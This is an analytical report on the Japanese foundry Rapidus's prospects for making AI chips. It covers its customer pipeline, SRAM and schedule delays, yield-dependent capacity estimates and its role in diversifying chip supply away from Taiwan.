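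Preferred Networks also signed a capital and business alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries on 31 August 2026, according to Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026). The collaboration covers social infrastructure and national security, where some buyers may insist on chips made in Japan, and that could favour Rapidus in the long run. For the next few years, though, Preferred Networks could just as easily spend new money at Samsung or TSMC.

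### The optical-link project

In October 2026 NEDO selected Preferred Networks and Tenstorrent to develop AI processors with optical links, which replace some of the electrical connections between chips with light. A small component beside the processor turns electrical signals into light, and another turns them back at the far end. Electrical wires lose more energy as they get longer and carry more data, a growing problem in AI systems, where many accelerators constantly exchange results.

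Preferred Networks' announcement, *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project* (2026), describes the work as research and development. Its headline and summary name the two designers but not Rapidus or any other manufacturer, so there is no good reason yet to count the project as future work for IIM-1.

Rapidus has a documented role in a related project. An outline from METI describes work by LSTC, the research association to which Rapidus belongs, on packages that combine electronic and optical parts. LSTC aims to carry about 10 terabits per second per millimetre of connection, roughly ten times the outline's figure for an optical fibre array, and to use at least 40% less power. It will also set up a packaging research centre at a university in Chitose. Preferred Networks and Tenstorrent could eventually use this technology, perhaps with Rapidus doing the packaging and another foundry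 making the processors.

### Fujitsu at 1.4nm

Fujitsu designed the processors for K and Fugaku, two Japanese supercomputers that each ranked as the world's fastest. It reportedly became a Rapidus shareholder in the February 2026 funding round, though it was not a founder. Its size makes it a more valuable potential customer than Preferred Networks, and it sells servers that could use the chips.

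Fujitsu plans to release its next processor, a 144-core data-centre CPU called MONAKA, in 2027. TSMC, not Rapidus, will make it at 2nm, according to TrendForce's *Fujitsu Taps TSMC for 2nm CPU* (2025), which also reported that Fujitsu saw Rapidus as important for diversifying its supply.

Press reports differ on which later chip Rapidus might make. In October 2025, TrendForce, citing Nikkei xTECH, reported that Fujitsu was considering Rapidus for MONAKA-X, a 1.4nm CPU due in 2029 and intended partly for Fugaku NEXT, a supercomputer that should start operating around 2030. In 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, instead described a 1.4nm neural processing unit (NPU), a type of AI accelerator, designed for inference. Asia Times (2026), citing Japanese media, described a device that combines NPUs with CPUs, and said Rapidus would make it in its second factory by the end of the decade.

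These reports most likely describe two parts of one long-term plan. According to a company roadmap (Fujitsu, 2025), Fujitsu was still studying whether to develop an NPU in the MONAKA-X generation and planned to merge the CPU and NPU in MONAKA-XX, due in 2031. METI's outline of Fujitsu's subsidised project shows a package with separate CPU and accelerator dies. The 2025 report was therefore about the CPU, and the 2026 reports are about an AI processor designed to work closely with a CPU. Because the dies are separate, Fujitsu could have Rapidus make the accelerator and leave the CPU with TSMC.

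METI's outline confirms the project and says that Fujitsu will use a "domestic fab", but it does not name Rapidus or mention 1.4nm. Rapidus is the obvious candidate, since it plans to make 1.4nm chips in Japan, but the claims about its role and the choice of process come from press reports.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the deal would be Rapidus's second confirmed order from a Japanese customer, after Canon's commitment to order image processors for cameras, but "order" overstates what Fujitsu has done so far. The reported ¥58 billion is for development, not wafers, and Fujitsu expects NEDO to cover about two-thirds of it. Fujitsu would then pay roughly ¥19 billion, most of which it would probably need to spend on design whichever foundry it chose.

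NEDO lists the project under design technology, together with an image-processing chip, an AI accelerator from IBM's Japanese subsidiary, and the LSTC edge accelerator that uses Tenstorrent's CPU. So public money is helping to pay for much of the design work that could bring Rapidus its first customers. IBM's chip could reach Rapidus sooner than Fujitsu's, because METI describes it as a 2nm design that will use Japan's advanced wafer and packaging plants.

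The schedule for a 1.4nm CPU looks difficult. The American chip company Broadcom began shipping the 2nm chip for MONAKA in February 2026, at least ten months before Fujitsu plans to release the processor. With a similar gap, a CPU released in 2029 would need its first chips in 2028 or very early in 2029. Rapidus plans to start building its second factory in 2027 and to begin 1.4nm production around 2029. Almost any delay in Chitose would therefore push MONAKA-X back and could hold up Fugaku NEXT. The NPU has a looser deadline and no supercomputer depends on it, so it is the safer chip for Fujitsu to try at Rapidus.

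## How much AI chip supply Rapidus could add

Koike said in February 2026 that Rapidus had given preliminary price quotations to around ten of the more than 60 companies it was talking to, according to Tom's Hardware. These quotations are rough estimates of what production would cost a chip designer, not orders, and none is publicly known to have led to a volume order.

Ten customers would be few for a factory that Rapidus plans to run at about 25,000 wafer starts per month. To fill it, each would have to order an average of 2,500 wafers a month, which would cost ¥90 billion to ¥105 billion a year at the reported price of ¥3 million to ¥3.5 million per 2nm wafer. By comparison, Tenstorrent's 1,000 planned Galaxy servers need about 530 wafers in total. Running the factory half empty wouldn't save Rapidus much, because the machines would lose value at the same rate.

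### Who is in the pipeline

IBM knows Rapidus's process better than any other potential customer because it developed the underlying technology. It designs processors for its own mainframes and servers, which Samsung makes. Its Japanese subsidiary is also designing a 2nm accelerator with public money. IBM has not announced a production order with Rapidus. An order would be valuable, but it would be weaker evidence of demand than one from a company with no stake in the technology.

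Esperanto Technologies, an American designer of RISC-V chips for inference, signed a memorandum of cooperation with Rapidus in May 2024. Esperanto began winding down its chip business in 2025, so the memorandum is unlikely to lead to anything.

The largest potential customers Koike has named are Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. He told the newspaper Nikkei in April 2025 that Rapidus was in talks with them, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. Any of them could probably fill a good part of IIM-1's capacity, but none has announced an agreement with Rapidus. Talks commit a large chip buyer to very little and may even help it bargain with TSMC. By autumn 2025, Koike was naming IBM and Tenstorrent as his leading prospects.

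Rapidus launched a network of design firms in October 2026. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital, saw incremental progress in the launch but no commercial traction, according to *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026). "The biggest question for Rapidus is still who will actually fill the fab," Chiou said.

A working chip that Rapidus made for an outside designer would be better evidence. TrendForce, citing Nikkei xTECH, reported in April that Rapidus planned to start making customer-designed 2nm test chips by late 2026. No customer has publicly confirmed receiving one.

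### Customers at the back of TSMC's queue

Rapidus may still find customers because 2nm chips are expected to be scarce, with a shortage of 10% to 30% forecast for 2030. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects TSMC to keep most of the market. But he told Okasaka and Nussey that plenty of customers in the remaining 20% can't get capacity from TSMC because their orders are small or they rank low on its priority list.

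These companies risk little by trying Rapidus, but they are the least likely to need 2,500 wafers a month, and a small company may struggle to pay for a 2nm design at all. Rapidus would need dozens of them as customers, or a few that grow quickly.

Companies that already have capacity at TSMC may worry about losing it if they move to Rapidus. One executive, who spoke anonymously because the deliberations were private, told Okasaka and Nussey that the company could not move everything to Rapidus. "If it didn't work out, we couldn't go back to TSMC," the executive said. This is only one person's view, but it makes sense when capacity is short, since TSMC could give the company's wafers to another customer and would have no reason to take the company back. A shortage pushes designers without capacity towards Rapidus but makes TSMC's existing customers more reluctant to move.

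An existing TSMC customer could limit its risk by giving Rapidus only one new product or a single chiplet, but then its order would not be large.

### The SRAM milestone

Bloomberg first reported Rapidus's trouble with SRAM in November 2026. Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). It had needed stable SRAM production by summer 2026 to start making 2nm chips on time, so it was at least several months behind.

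SRAM cells must have an extremely low failure rate. Each cell stores one bit, so 100 megabytes of on-chip memory takes 800 million cells. If one in a million failed, the chip would have 800 bad cells. Designers include spare rows and columns to replace some faulty ones, but this only works when faults are rare. Rapidus has had good individual transistors since July 2025, but a foundry can reach that stage and still be far from making a usable processor.

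Rapidus responded that it was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research and development details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). It published no SRAM results that would settle the matter.

Jiji Press reported at about the same time that Rapidus was struggling to improve its yield and that production would slip into fiscal 2028. METI denied both reports, and on 13 November economy minister Ryosei Akazawa said the original plan still held. FACTA's *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026), published two days later, argued that the situation was worse than either report suggested because the process design kit (PDK) was badly delayed.

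### The postponement of 3 December

FACTA was at least partly right. On 3 December Rapidus said it would begin producing some 2nm chips by March 2028, as planned, but others would follow in the year to March 2029 or later. A spokesperson blamed the rapid development of AI, which kept raising fabless companies' technical requirements, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026).

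Rapidus had planned to finish both of its 2nm kits in fiscal 2026. According to Faisal's summary of Nikkei's report, it now expects to deliver the standard kit, for cars and robots, as early as the start of 2027, and the high-performance kit, for AI data centres, around 2028. METI's outline put data-centre customers first, but they now come second. This delays most of the revenue, because the large orders will probably be for high-performance chips. Nikkei expects only limited volumes of standard chips in fiscal 2027.

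Reuters reported that Rapidus had planned a single kit to suit every customer, while Nikkei reported that it had planned two kits due at the same time. In either account, Rapidus had intended to serve both groups of customers at once and now won't.

Even the new dates leave designers little time. The Japanese government estimates that a 3nm chip takes nearly two years to go from development to production. At that pace, a company that started with the finished high-performance kit in January 2028 would reach production around the end of 2029, in fiscal 2029. Designers can save some time by starting with preliminary versions, but they risk having to redo work when the rules change. The standard kit also leaves little time, since it may arrive only nine to fifteen months before production begins. The first standard chips will almost certainly have to come from companies already working with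 the early kit.

Rapidus's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. AI chip designers keep asking for more, and they probably wouldn't send requirements to a foundry they had ruled out. However, 环球网 cites a Nikkei report that Rapidus was well behind in improving its memory cells and still had problems with the production technology it needs for stable output. Those problems would have threatened the schedule regardless of what customers wanted.

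The delay puts Rapidus further behind TSMC, which, according to Nikkei, began stable 2nm production for Apple in summer 2026. If Rapidus's first AI data-centre chips arrive in fiscal 2028, they will come roughly two to three years after that. In March, before the delay, Rapidus's chief technology officer, Kazunari Ishimaru, was aiming to narrow the gap to around six months at 1nm, two generations after 2nm.

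Rapidus also planned to reach positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and list its shares in fiscal 2031, and both will now be harder. The factory is unlikely to close over this, because Akazawa said in October that the government would keep supporting the company until it was financially viable.

### How many chips the factory could make

If the process works and orders arrive, IIM-1 should start at about 6,000 wafers per month and rise to roughly 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. Rapidus must first install and calibrate more than 200 machines.

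A standard approximation for the number of whole chips on a round wafer is

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S),

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300mm wafer and an 800mm² chip, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, this gives about 88 minus 24, or 64 whole chips.

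At a yield of 50%, 6,000 wafers a month would give about 192,000 working chips and 25,000 wafers would give 800,000. But 50% is only an assumption, because Rapidus has published no yield. The result changes a great deal with other values:

| Yield | Working chips per month from 6,000 wafers | Working chips per month from 25,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38,400 | 160,000 |
| 30% | 115,200 | 480,000 |
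| 50% | 192,000 | 800,000 |
| 70% | 268,800 | 1,120,000 |

A 50% yield on a chip this large would be very good for a new foundry. In November 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that Samsung's 2nm yield had reached 55% to 60%, with a target of 70% by year-end. Samsung's figure can't be applied directly to a chip this large, because yield depends on chip size and the first 2nm products are often small phone processors. In the simple defect model from the Tenstorrent section, a 50% yield at 800mm² requires fewer than 0.09 defects per square centimetre. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yield falls to about 2%, or roughly one working chip per wafer, and IIM-1 would make about 29,000 working chips a month at full capacity.

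If the designer splits the 800mm² chip into four 200mm² chiplets, about 306 fit on a wafer. At the same 0.5 defects per square centimetre, around 37% of them work, enough for 28 complete sets per wafer instead of one large chip. This leaves out the extra area for connections between the chiplets and any losses in packaging. Designers of large AI chips can also switch off a few faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip. Both methods make Rapidus more usable for AI accelerators than the defect count alone would suggest, but neither can make up for SRAM that doesn't work.

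These totals assume that IIM-1 makes only large AI chips, but under the new schedule it will start with chips for cars and robots. If AI data-centre chips later took a quarter of 25,000 wafers, a 50% yield would give 200,000 working chips a month. Some accelerators use more than one large chip. Nvidia's Blackwell has two in each package, so 200,000 chips would be enough for 100,000 accelerators of that kind.

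TSMC doesn't publish its 2nm capacity, but press estimates from 2025 put it at around 100,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. Rapidus would start with 6% of that capacity and grow to 25%. But if TSMC achieved a 70% yield on the 800mm² chip and Rapidus 30%, Rapidus's 25,000 wafers would produce only about 11% as many working chips as TSMC's 100,000. TSMC will also keep expanding while Rapidus builds up.

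An extra 25,000 wafers a month would still be useful in a shortage, especially to companies that TSMC gives the lowest priority. But reaching that volume depends heavily on yield, which a Kyoto News report relayed by DIGITIMES called Rapidus's most difficult hurdle.

### A factory outside Taiwan

Many chip buyers worry that a Chinese move against Taiwan could cut off TSMC's main factories. Rapidus's IIM-1 factory would give buyers geographic diversification, because it could still make some chips if Taiwan's factories stopped. Rapidus can't offer full diversification, in which no single company or country could halt production.

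The factory depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML delivered the first to Chitose in December 2024. An AI accelerator also needs HBM, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The accelerator's designers use software from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys, and the manufacturing process comes from IBM.

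In a crisis limited to Taiwan, most of these suppliers could keep operating. ASML could still service machines in Hokkaido, and Cadence's software would still run. Packaging is the weak point, because TSMC does much of the world's advanced AI packaging in Taiwan. Rapidus plans to have its own packaging line ready for volume work in fiscal 2028. Until that line is ready, a customer that sent wafers from Chitose to Taiwan for packaging would gain very little protection.

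Relying on one factory in Hokkaido has its own risks. An earthquake in September 2018 cut power to almost the whole island. Daishiro Yamagiwa, who heads the ruling party's parliamentary group on chip strategy, told Okasaka and Nussey that Rapidus might eventually manufacture in the United States, but the company would first have to succeed in Chitose.

Samsung is the most direct alternative, because it has made 2nm chips since 2025, produces HBM and packages AI accelerators. Its weakness has been yield. Kazuyoshi Saito, an analyst at IwaiCosmo Securities, pointed out that even Samsung has struggled to run advanced factories stably and profitably. That may encourage designers to look for a third supplier, but it gives little reason to expect a newcomer to find the work easier. Samsung has reportedly delayed its 1.4nm production from 2027 to 2029, the year Rapidus hopes to start its own, to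 concentrate on 2nm yield.

Intel's 18A process is roughly comparable to 2nm, and Intel already uses it for its own processors. Intel also has factories in the United States, which suits American chip designers worried about Taiwan. But some of those designers compete with Intel in processors and may not want to depend on it for manufacturing. Rapidus sells no chips of its own, so it has no such conflict.

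TSMC's plants abroad may be the easiest choice for its existing customers, because a designer can move a chip between two TSMC factories running the same process without redoing the whole physical layout. TSMC has made 4nm chips in Arizona since late 2024. Its second plant in Kumamoto, Japan, should begin 3nm production around 2028, according to Tom's Hardware, about when Rapidus hopes to start on AI data-centre chips. A customer that used Kumamoto would still depend on TSMC, but its chips would be made outside Taiwan by a supplier with a long production record.

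As of July 2026, TSMC had no plans to make chips more advanced than 3nm in Japan. A buyer that insists on a 2nm chip made in Japan, perhaps for national security work, would therefore have to use Rapidus. There may be enough such buyers to keep a small production line busy, but probably not enough to use 25,000 wafers a month.
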